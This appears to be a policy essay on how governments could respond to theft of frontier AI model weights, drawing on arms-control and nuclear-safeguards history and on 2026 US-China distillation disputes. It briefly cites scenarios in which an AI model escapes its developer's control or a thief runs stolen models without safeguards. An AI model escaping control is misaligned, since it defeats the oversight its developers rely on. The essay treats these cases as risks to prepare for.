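Defences against biological weapons take longer to prepare than software patches. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, who dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (*Infinite Potential*, 2026), the players concluded that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible and turned to medical countermeasures and better detection of threats. A country that starts stockpiling drugs after a theft may be too late.

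Warning allies takes little effort, and they can use the warning to check their own networks, patch their software and watch for suspicious orders of chips. The government has to decide whom to tell, because a wide warning also alerts the thief that the theft has been noticed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports that this choice was one of the main subjects of discussion among senior German, Dutch and French officials in simulated AI crises. Their options ranged from telling a few trusted partners to telling potential adversaries as well.

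Building a better model is the nearest equivalent to building more missiles, since it restores the developer's lead even though the thief keeps the stolen model. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose a theft erases an eight-month lead, and the developer responds by having its next model ready in four months instead of six. The thief is level with the developer for those four months, and the developer then regains a lead two months sooner than it otherwise would have.

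Rosen and Covino note that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. Pessimists overlook these models when they reply that a developer in a race is already going as fast as it can. A developer that loses an older public model may already have its successor and still be ahead. But if the thief took the best internal model, the victim has no better model, and the quickest way to produce one may be to cut safety testing.

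The developer also has to keep the thief from stealing the successor. The forum post *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that laboratories would tighten their security so much after a theft that a thief might have only "one chance". If so, the thief cannot easily replace the copy as it becomes outdated. But the thief can also use the copy to speed up its own research, and the developer then has to stay ahead of a faster competitor.

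### The 2024 scenario and later exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a clear early account of a stolen-weights emergency, gives little support to the view that a detected theft can be answered in time. In its scenario, an American company has a model that makes AI research about ten times faster, and plans to stop development for at least a few months while it works on ways to control the model. Before it can do so, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems without proper safeguards. The foreign power may lose control of those systems or use them to attack other countries.

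The paper considers what the federal government could detect and do in three scenarios. If a model escapes control inside an American company, the steps for the first 48 hours are to stop development, secure the weights and call in experts. For stolen weights, the paper describes only prevention. The government could lock down the data centre, approach the suspected attacker diplomatically, or disrupt its hacking operations before it strikes. Once the weights are out, according to the paper, the government has "few options" and may need an agreement with everyone who has a copy.

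The thief they describe benefits unusually fast because the stolen model can speed up the development of its successor. They warn that in an AI emergency the government may have only days or weeks to respond, so few of the responses in the table would arrive in time. Their conclusion is weaker for a model that is merely very good at programming. They suggest limiting China's access to computing power in the loss-of-control scenario but don't apply the idea to the theft, where it would at least slow the thief down.

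We have learned little about stolen weights from public exercises since then. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. CISA did not disclose what incident the participants simulated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

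The exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran come closer to the case of weight theft. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers responding to criminals who used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, and the ministers lost the leverage they had had over the original developer. A victim of weight theft would be in a similar position, though it would face one secretive state rather than anyone with internet access.

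The officials lost time debating what they were facing because nobody had agreed beforehand on what counted as a national crisis. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. Each of these delays would lengthen R, but governments can prevent much of the delay by preparing before a theft. Rosen and Covino propose tying warning signs to responses agreed in advance, such as stronger export controls, and creating a council that could quickly summon experts who already have security clearances.

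### Sabotage

Sabotage can keep a thief from benefiting from stolen weights. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to disable any rival project that might gain a monopoly on superintelligence or lose control of it. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying, then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, and finally bomb them, although they think bombing is probably unnecessary.

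Applying this doctrine to a project built on a stolen model is an inference, and the fit is imperfect. The doctrine is concerned with projects that threaten other states' survival, wherever their weights came from. A country that was eight months behind and has now drawn level does not have a monopoly, and its theft may even have prevented one. The paper's example of an escalation ladder includes stealing model weights among the acts of covert sabotage, so a thief could claim to be following the doctrine. The paper also treats theft by a rival superpower as less dangerous than the public release of a model that could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction.

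Their argument would apply to a thief that used thousands of copies to automate AI research, especially without safeguards. But sabotage would be harder than against an ordinary training project. A saboteur can make a large training run fail by quietly corrupting it for long enough, but a thief whose running copy is damaged can reload the weights from a disk. The saboteur would have to keep damaging chips, cooling or power supplies, which would only delay the thief's benefit. If the copies share a data centre with ordinary chatbots, the attack would also disrupt the consumer services that the authors want to spare.

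The main objection is that sabotage could escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a rival could misread a cyberattack, and that AI may make attackers harder to identify, which raises the risk of severe conflict between great powers. They propose that states make their escalation ladders clear to one another beforehand and build data centres far from cities. These steps may reduce misunderstandings, but the thief could understand the attack and still retaliate. It might regard copying a file as ordinary espionage and wrecking a power plant as an act of war. The United States would also have a lot to lose in such an exchange, because its lead in computing power gives it more data centres to hit. The more severe forms of sabotage look out of proportion to the theft of a model that merely closes a commercial gap.

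### Acting without a name

A government has to know who stole a model before it can sabotage the thief's project or punish the country responsible. In cyber war games described in a report reposted by the Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when unsure whether a government was behind an attack, and one participant described having to "hurry up and wait".

Distillation shows how long public attribution can take, even when the victim can see the accounts involved. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026, according to InfoCom. In April the White House blamed foreign actors for copying American models, but its memo named no specific Chinese models, as The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* noted. On 8 September, seven months after Anthropic's accusation, American security agencies named the same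 three companies and three others. They said the activity dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew of it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies may have been sure much earlier and had other reasons to wait, but a government that needs allies to join its sanctions also has to convince those allies.

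Most of the responses in the table can start as soon as the victim knows that the weights have been stolen. A government can tighten export controls with or without knowing who the thief is. If it doesn't know, it can tighten the rules for every country it already restricts without accusing any of them, but this would anger governments that did nothing.

Suppose the victim discovers a theft after 30 days, and the thief finds useful software flaws by day 45 and runs the model on a large scale by day 270. General chip restrictions that take 90 days to work would take effect on day 120, well before the large-scale use begins. If the government first spends 200 days identifying the thief, they would take effect on day 320, 50 days too late. An emergency patching programme that needs 60 days would finish on day 90, 45 days after the thief finds its first flaws. To finish before the thief finds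 them, the programme would have to start before the victim knows about the theft.

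## The view that punishment after the fact prevents the next theft

A punishment that arrives after the thief has begun to benefit fails the test D + R < B. On this view it may still be worth imposing, because the thief and other governments may decide against a future theft if they expect to be caught and punished.

### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé published *After Detection—What?* in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961, while Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Most of the debate was about how well instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that a government planning to cheat would care more about what happened to it after it was caught. His RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), had argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator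 unless the violator fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, points out that Iklé meant the article's title as a real question, though people who remember it often take it as a sneer at arms control. Iklé went through the possible answers. He expected little of world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would have some effect, though more on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that governments would find them hard to keep up. The injured country might have long-term policies that seemed more promising than answering an evasion that had already succeeded.

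Iklé divided military reactions into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and he doubted that they would deter anyone. A cheater who faces only restoration can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gets ahead if nobody notices and is no worse off than before if somebody does. Punitive measures go further, because the injured country treats the violation as proof of hostile intentions, gives up its own restraint and spends more on weapons. The cheater may then end up weaker than if it had kept its word. But the injured country must be willing to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

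Iklé was writing about nuclear tests, so applying his distinction to AI models is an inference. Repairing software, warning allies and bringing forward a successor model are restorative, because they reduce the thief's gain without leaving it worse off than if it had stolen nothing. The thief is also in a better position than Iklé's cheater, because it still has the model after the victim takes these steps. Sabotage and chip restrictions aimed at one country could be punitive.

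Roberts, writing forty years later, was less gloomy. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies for handling suspected violations. But he also saw obstacles that Iklé had not. When a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the rest have little reason to help with enforcement. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's. A government that asked its allies to punish the theft of an American model could meet the same indifference, especially in countries whose companies would like a cheap alternative to American AI.

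Allies may also doubt the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it. They would have an easier excuse after a computer intrusion, because an intelligence agency might withhold its best evidence to avoid showing the thief how it was caught.

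### How large the punishment has to be

Iklé's principle can be written as a condition. Let G be what a state gains by stealing a model, p the chance that the victim catches and identifies it, and L the cost of the punishment to the thief. Stealing is a bad bet for the thief if

p × L > G.

Economists use much the same reasoning about ordinary crime. Suppose G is 10, in whatever units the thief measures gains, and p is 0.3. To deter the theft, the thief's loss from punishment must then exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. A punishment of 10, equal to the gain, would leave the thief with an expected net gain of 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.

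The condition assumes that a thief who is caught keeps what it gained, as the holder of a stolen model would. If the victim could take the gain away, the thief would profit only in the 70 percent of cases in which it escaped, and a punishment above 0.7 × 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 23, would be enough. Because the copy is permanent, the necessary punishment is more than 40 percent larger. Deterrence is still possible on this view, though not on the pessimists'. L also includes any compensation the thief actually has to pay.

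Deterrence depends on the thief's own estimate of p. Hackers who have broken into many networks unnoticed may put p at 0.1, in which case L has to exceed 100. The victim can correct that estimate by announcing the intrusions it detects, but each announcement helps hackers learn how to avoid detection next time.

A thief who is caught may also go unpunished. If w is the chance that the victim carries out its threat, the condition becomes p × w × L > G. With the same G and p and an even chance that the victim backs down, L has to exceed about 67. Iklé's question was largely about w, which better detection does not raise. A government can raise w only by showing that it will accept the consequences of punishing somebody.

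The punishment also has to depend on the theft, because a state that expects sanctions either way loses nothing extra by stealing. If the state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the victim will punish it for a theft it did not commit, only the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 counts, and L has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50. This is a serious problem for threats to restrict chips, because the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 for reasons unrelated to stolen models.

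Lowering G is often easier than raising L. If early software repairs cut the gain from 10 to 6, a punishment of just over 20 is enough to deter the theft. So the responses that optimists favour also make a threat of retaliation more convincing, even when they come too late to remove the thief's whole gain.

### Delay, and a victim too weak to punish

A punishment that comes years later weighs less on the decision to steal. The usual method is to divide the size of the punishment by (1 + r) for each year of delay, where r is the decision-maker's annual discount rate. At 10 percent, a punishment three years later has to exceed 33.3 × 1.1³, or about 44, to deter the theft. A leader who is unsure of staying in power, or who thinks the next two years will decide the AI race, may discount at 30 percent, which raises the figure to about 73.

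Delay also gives the victim time to lose interest. A new president may want a trade deal, or the public may have forgotten the theft. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the victim drops the matter, there is only a 51 percent chance that it is still pursuing the matter after three years. With a 10 percent discount rate, L then has to be about 87. Governments can reduce this problem by setting automatic penalties in advance, though a president can usually find a way around them.

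The condition also fails if the theft itself reduces the victim's power to punish. A country can impose nearly the same sanctions after losing the design of a jet engine, but it may not be able to after losing its best AI model. If part of the threat was to cut the thief off from American models, that part no longer matters to the thief. The thief may also be able to use the stolen model for cyberattacks on the victim, which could deter the victim from punishing it.

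Suppose that before the theft the victim has the power to impose a punishment L of 40. With p at 0.3, the expected punishment is 12, more than the gain of 10, so the threat seems sufficient. But if the theft reduces the victim's power to punish by a third, L drops to about 27 and the expected punishment to 8. The thief can work this out in advance, so the threat does not prevent the theft.

This weakness is greatest for the most valuable models. A stolen chatbot that closes a commercial gap might be worth 10 to the thief, while a model that could speed up AI research enough to decide the race might be worth 100, and L would then have to exceed 333. Few punishments short of war are that severe, and the thief might not believe a threat of war over a computer file. The thief might also have no need to steal again, so punishing it could deter only others.

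Penalties that don't depend on the victim's lead in AI remain more effective after a theft. Examples are losing access to the American consumer market and forfeiting money deposited in advance. Allies who have not been robbed keep their full power to punish, which is a good reason to recruit them before a theft, despite the indifference that Roberts describes.

### The pledge of September 2015

The closest thing to a test of this view is the pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. According to *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, Carnegie Endowment, 2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between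 hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. Two months after the pledge, the G20 leaders adopted nearly the same words.

American threats came before the pledge. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted Chinese military officers for hacking and economic espionage. By August 2015, a month before Xi was due in Washington, the administration was, Burke writes, reportedly preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from the thefts. By the terms of the condition, the threat was well designed. The indictments showed that the United States could identify individual hackers, the sanctions would have hit the firms that gained, and the administration could drop the sanctions if China changed its behaviour.

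In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published the best-known measurement of what followed. It reported that the number of networks broken into by 72 hacking groups it believed to be based in China fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Most of the fall took place before the two presidents met in September 2015, which suggests that their pledge was not its main cause. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, soon after the indictments and more than a year before the meeting.

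The timing fits the view that punishment, in this case the indictments, deters theft, but it also fits explanations that have little to do with American pressure. Xi was fighting corruption in the People's Liberation Army and reorganising it, so officers who had been selling stolen secrets on the side had reason to stop. Burke reports the argument that Xi accepted the pledge because it helped with both, and because he wanted Chinese hackers to become more sophisticated and less conspicuous. FireEye itself credited a mixture of military reform, public exposure and American government action.

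FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its numbers would also have fallen if the hackers had mainly become quieter. A threat that teaches thieves to hide better lowers p and so makes the next theft less risky for them. The other early evidence is also discouraging. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, a rival security company, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the day after the announcement. Both companies sold protection against such attacks and saw only part of the world's networks.

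By 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. In March the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese cyber-theft had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's security ministry, and the deputy attorney general called the campaign a violation of the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations, and the two men were out of reach of American courts.

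The heavier punishment, tariffs, began in July 2018, nearly three years after the pledge. They were a poor deterrent to hacking because Beijing could not tell how far they would fall if the hacking stopped. The official case for them combined cyber-theft with complaints about forced technology transfer, licensing rules and Chinese investment.

Burke gives two further reasons why the pledge may have decayed. Xi may have regarded it as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. The two presidents also never defined the difference between commercial and national-security hacking, and many new technologies serve both purposes. Chinese leaders could steal such a technology for what they considered security reasons and believe that they had kept their word. The Trump administration made the distinction even less clear by treating economic security as national security.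 An AI model can both write software for companies and find flaws in an enemy's networks, so a no-theft pledge that copied the 2015 wording would let a thief claim that it took the model for its armed forces.

Some evidence supports deterrence, mostly for the indictments and the threat of sanctions. Any effect they had seems to have worn off within two or three years, and Washington had no penalty ready for a broken pledge.

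### Accusations and penalties in 2026

The United States has since had a similar quarrel with China over distillation. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, The Next Web reported. A bill to punish such copying, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, followed on 15 April. It would require the government to assess attempts to extract the abilities of American models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

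The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published the White House memorandum on distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them defend themselves and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalty. Semafor noted that Trump was due in Beijing within weeks.

The administration had a penalty available by June. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. A company on that list generally cannot buy controlled American technology without a licence, which officials normally refuse. The administration held the additions back to avoid friction with Beijing, the sort of hesitation Iklé had predicted in 1961.

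In July American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said Chinese retaliation for punitive measures could wreck the planned AI talks and the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Beijing was considering restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models. Restrictions would hurt the many foreign companies that use these models because they are cheap, but Chinese developers would also lose customers.

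The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA made the most detailed accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said which American systems each had distilled and why, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026). The agencies said the companies sent requests through several routes to get around restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

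China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It also described distillation as a common practice among AI developers everywhere, a defense Beijing could still use if its denial failed. The ministry suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models. It promised "resolute" countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, but said in the same statement that it was willing to hold talks.

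Washington did impose penalties that autumn, but it justified them on other grounds. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's products out of all federal civilian computer systems. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the department argued that DeepSeek could send government employees' data to servers in China, where the Chinese government could access it. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting advanced chips to China, on the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that without an additional designation the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagreed, because other American rules already cover such chips wherever they are made.

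The third measure did the most damage. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad, and expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

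A delay of six months or more is a large L for a company in Moonshot's position. But the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer that had never distilled anything would lose the same access. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the American campaign a new round of technology controls carried out "in the name of distillation". If officials in Beijing agree, they will expect the controls to continue however their companies behave. The Commerce Department reviews licence requests case by case, so it could weaken that belief by refusing companies that distil and approving those that stop, provided it told companies that this was its policy.

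Better defences have done more than threats to slow distillation. One of the Reuters sources said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such measures hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on computing power, because distilled answers are most useful for the refinements between major releases. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. A company's safeguards protect only its own models, so a copier can move on to a less careful rival, whereas a government penalty could apply whichever company's models were copied.

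The accusations themselves seem to have deterred little. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, more than twelve times the figure in its earlier accusation. The increase doesn't prove that distillation grew, because the two counts cover different companies and Anthropic may have become better at detecting such exchanges, but there is no sign that naming the companies made them stop.

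### What carries over to stolen weights

Press coverage sometimes confuses distillation with weight theft. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the April memorandum as an account of foreigners breaking into American networks. The joint advisory described companies accessing models' answers in ways that violated the model owners' terms of use.

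Distillation has a higher p than weight theft because distillers have to go through the owner's service, and a smaller G because they get only part of the model's abilities. If distillation is worth 4 to a state and p is 0.8, a punishment of 5 is enough to deter it. Weight theft with a gain of 10 and a p of 0.3 requires a punishment of 33, nearly seven times as much. These figures are invented, but the higher p and the smaller G both reduce the punishment needed to deter distillation.

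China can defend distillation as common practice, and some foreign engineers would agree. It could hardly defend breaking into a laboratory and copying its most valuable file the same way, so the dispute would be about whether it had done so. Allies that were unconcerned by distillation might join sanctions over theft if they believed the evidence.

The behaviour of the two governments carries over best. In 2026 the United States threatened sanctions but, to protect relations with Beijing, held back a penalty it had ready. China answered each accusation with a denial and a threat of its own. Washington would probably move faster over a stolen frontier model, because it would have lost much more. But it would also have more reason to hesitate, because the thief would have a powerful new tool for retaliation. Someone in Beijing estimating w from the events of 2026 would probably not put it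 very high.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

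On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, that agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

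Neither government had publicly announced theft as a subject of discussion by the end of November. The officials may have discussed it in private, since the quarrel over distillation was going on at the same time. The incident channel could in principle carry a warning about stolen weights, and both governments would want to know if criminals had taken them. But if the victim suspected the other government, the warning would be an accusation.

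The dialogue also affects how believable a threat of punishment is. Washington would not like to lose the talks, which gives it another reason to overlook a theft. Beijing would lose them too if Washington walked out. Suspending the talks would take a day, far less time than imposing new sanctions, but it would close the channel just when the two governments had a dangerous incident to discuss.

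## Whether arms-control violations can really be undone

A government can make a rival scrap an illegal missile, but no government can recall stolen model weights. Pessimists therefore treat the theft of weights as a special case. The contrast fits some arms-control violations well but nuclear ones badly.

### The missiles that came to light in 1990

The SS-23s in Eastern Europe best support the contrast, because Washington overlooked them for years and their owners have since destroyed them all. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union transferred 24 of the missiles each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It then declared 239 SS-23s of its own, and American inspectors monitored their destruction. The 72 missiles it left out were nearly a quarter of the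 known total.

In *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, blamed American intelligence agencies for knowing too little even to suspect that the missiles were in Eastern Europe. He thought the agencies would have remained unaware of them if the region's communist governments had not fallen.

Whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty depended on who owned the missiles and when they had acquired them. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing, to countries that were not parties to the treaty. Hyde conceded that this might be technically correct. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith, because Soviet negotiators had kept quiet about the transfers while demanding that West Germany give up its Pershing missiles. A senior American official predicted to the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the Soviets would look "conniving". But the Americans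 had helped to create the loophole. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, recounts that Moscow wanted the treaty to bind West Germany too, while Washington insisted on a treaty between the superpowers alone. Although the United States found a probable violation in 1991, Ivanova (2002), in *Bulgaria Reaffirms Plan to Destroy SS-23 Missiles*, described the Soviet allies' possession of the missiles as contrary to the treaty's intent but not officially a violation.

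Getting rid of the missiles took much longer than finding them. Richter reports that the East German stock was gone in November 1991 and the Czech stock in 1996. Slovakia destroyed its last six in October 2000 with American money, according to the Arms Control Association's *Slovakia Completes Destruction of SS-23s* (2000). BTA's *Bulgaria Completes Demolition of SS-23, Scud, FROG Missile Systems* names four Bulgarian prime ministers, from both left and right, who resisted American offers between 1990 and 2001 because they saw the missiles as a powerful deterrent. The next government gave way after the American embassy warned that keeping them would block Bulgaria's entry into NATO. Washington paid for the demolition, which ended in October 2002, twelve and a half years after the East German announcement.

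A response that slow would have been useless against a serious threat. The delay did little harm here because Moscow had supplied no nuclear warheads, and by 1997 Washington had secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry them. No one had forced the violator to disarm, either. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and the missiles belonged to governments that wanted good relations with the West.

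Moscow's gain from concealing the missiles was harder to reverse. The Senate approved the treaty in 1988 without knowing about them, and destroying them in 2002 did not let senators reconsider their votes.

### When the violator refuses

The Krasnoyarsk radar case comes closer to a reversal under pressure. The Reagan administration told Moscow to expect no new agreements on long-range missiles or missile defence until it corrected the violation. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department paper (Ford, 2020), the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually admitted a clear breach, and the Soviets had begun dismantling the radar by 1991. President Bush kept up the pressure that year, writing to congressional leaders that anything less than full compliance with past treaties would affect America's judgement of future ones (Bush, 1991).

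The same approach failed with the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. Russia began flight tests in 2008. The United States raised the issue with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied the violation, put the missile into full production and deployed several battalions. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, and Russia kept the missiles.

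The 9M729 missile is no harder to cut up than the SS-23, but Moscow's aims had changed. In the late 1980s it wanted new agreements with Washington, while by 2004, according to Ford, it openly wanted to end or change the INF Treaty. A violator that can reverse a violation still needs a reason to, and the victim may be unable to give it one. A government holding stolen weights might also agree to delete them in exchange for something it wanted, but satellites could not confirm the deletion as they could confirm that a radar had been dismantled.

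### Days to make a bomb, a month to notice

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states without nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in civil use. The standard safeguards agreement has two aims, the "timely detection" of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

To make the first aim measurable, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. In the current IAEA glossary, from 2022, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. Thomas Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks these figures are far too high. His group estimated that a highly skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from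 one kilogram of plutonium, and it proposed cutting the quantities for bomb-usable material to about one-eighth.

The IAEA then estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal bomb components. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. This "conversion time" is therefore a slightly pessimistic estimate of B, the time to benefit.

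Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the conversion times with the inspection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary. Those goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The conversion times are the same in the 2022 edition. The last column below assumes that the state diverts the material just after an inspection and that the IAEA meets its goal exactly.

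| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) | How late detection can come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | About 3 weeks |
| Pure compounds of either, or fresh fuel containing plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | Up to 2 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | Up to 9 months |

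In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time, even before counting the time needed to respond. This matters most for separated plutonium. Reactors create plutonium inside their fuel, where intense radiation protects it. Some countries dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium to use as new fuel, a process called reprocessing. While they store the plutonium, they lawfully hold material that could be made into a bomb in days or weeks.

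Suppose such a country has 8 kilograms of plutonium metal in a store that inspectors visit every 30 days. It removes the metal the evening after a visit and has finished components ten days later. The inspectors discover the loss on day 30, so D is 30 and B is 10. If the country removed the metal at a random time, it would have a one-in-three chance of being caught within ten days, but it has no reason to choose the time at random. More frequent visits would not satisfy the test if governments needed even two weeks to respond, because the largest tolerable detection delay would be 10 − 14 = −4 days, and the inspectors would have to discover the diversion before it happened.

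Cochran drew the same conclusion from the IAEA's procedures. A month is longer than the conversion time, and he thought both were too short for diplomatic pressure to work. The agency's staff could not finish their report to its Board of Governors in time for the Board to alert the UN Security Council. He also doubted that inspectors would notice every diversion. A reprocessing plant typically cannot account for 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through it. For a small plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium, the discrepancy is 4 to 8 kilograms a year, up to one significant quantity. A commercial plant can be ten times larger and could have a discrepancy of that size in about a month.

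Some of these figures may have changed in practice. The IAEA now draws up a separate plan for each country, and the 2022 entry on the timeliness of inspections gives no number of months. Where a state permits it, the IAEA can also receive some monitoring data remotely, which shortens D. Neither change lengthens the conversion time.

### The critics, and the case for deterrence

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter had made the general argument in a 1976 *Foreign Policy* article, *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules*. He pointed out that a country could accumulate plutonium openly, under inspection and for a civil purpose, and come so close to a bomb that the last step would take less time than any response. Inspection could not provide the timely warning that governments expected, because accumulating the plutonium was legal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center,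 a Washington research group, has carried on this argument, and Cochran wrote his paper for a conference the center held with King's College London.

Wohlstetter proposed keeping countries further from the bomb by excluding separated plutonium, and the plants that make it, from ordinary commerce. President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, partly hoping that other countries would follow. Britain, France and Japan continued reprocessing.

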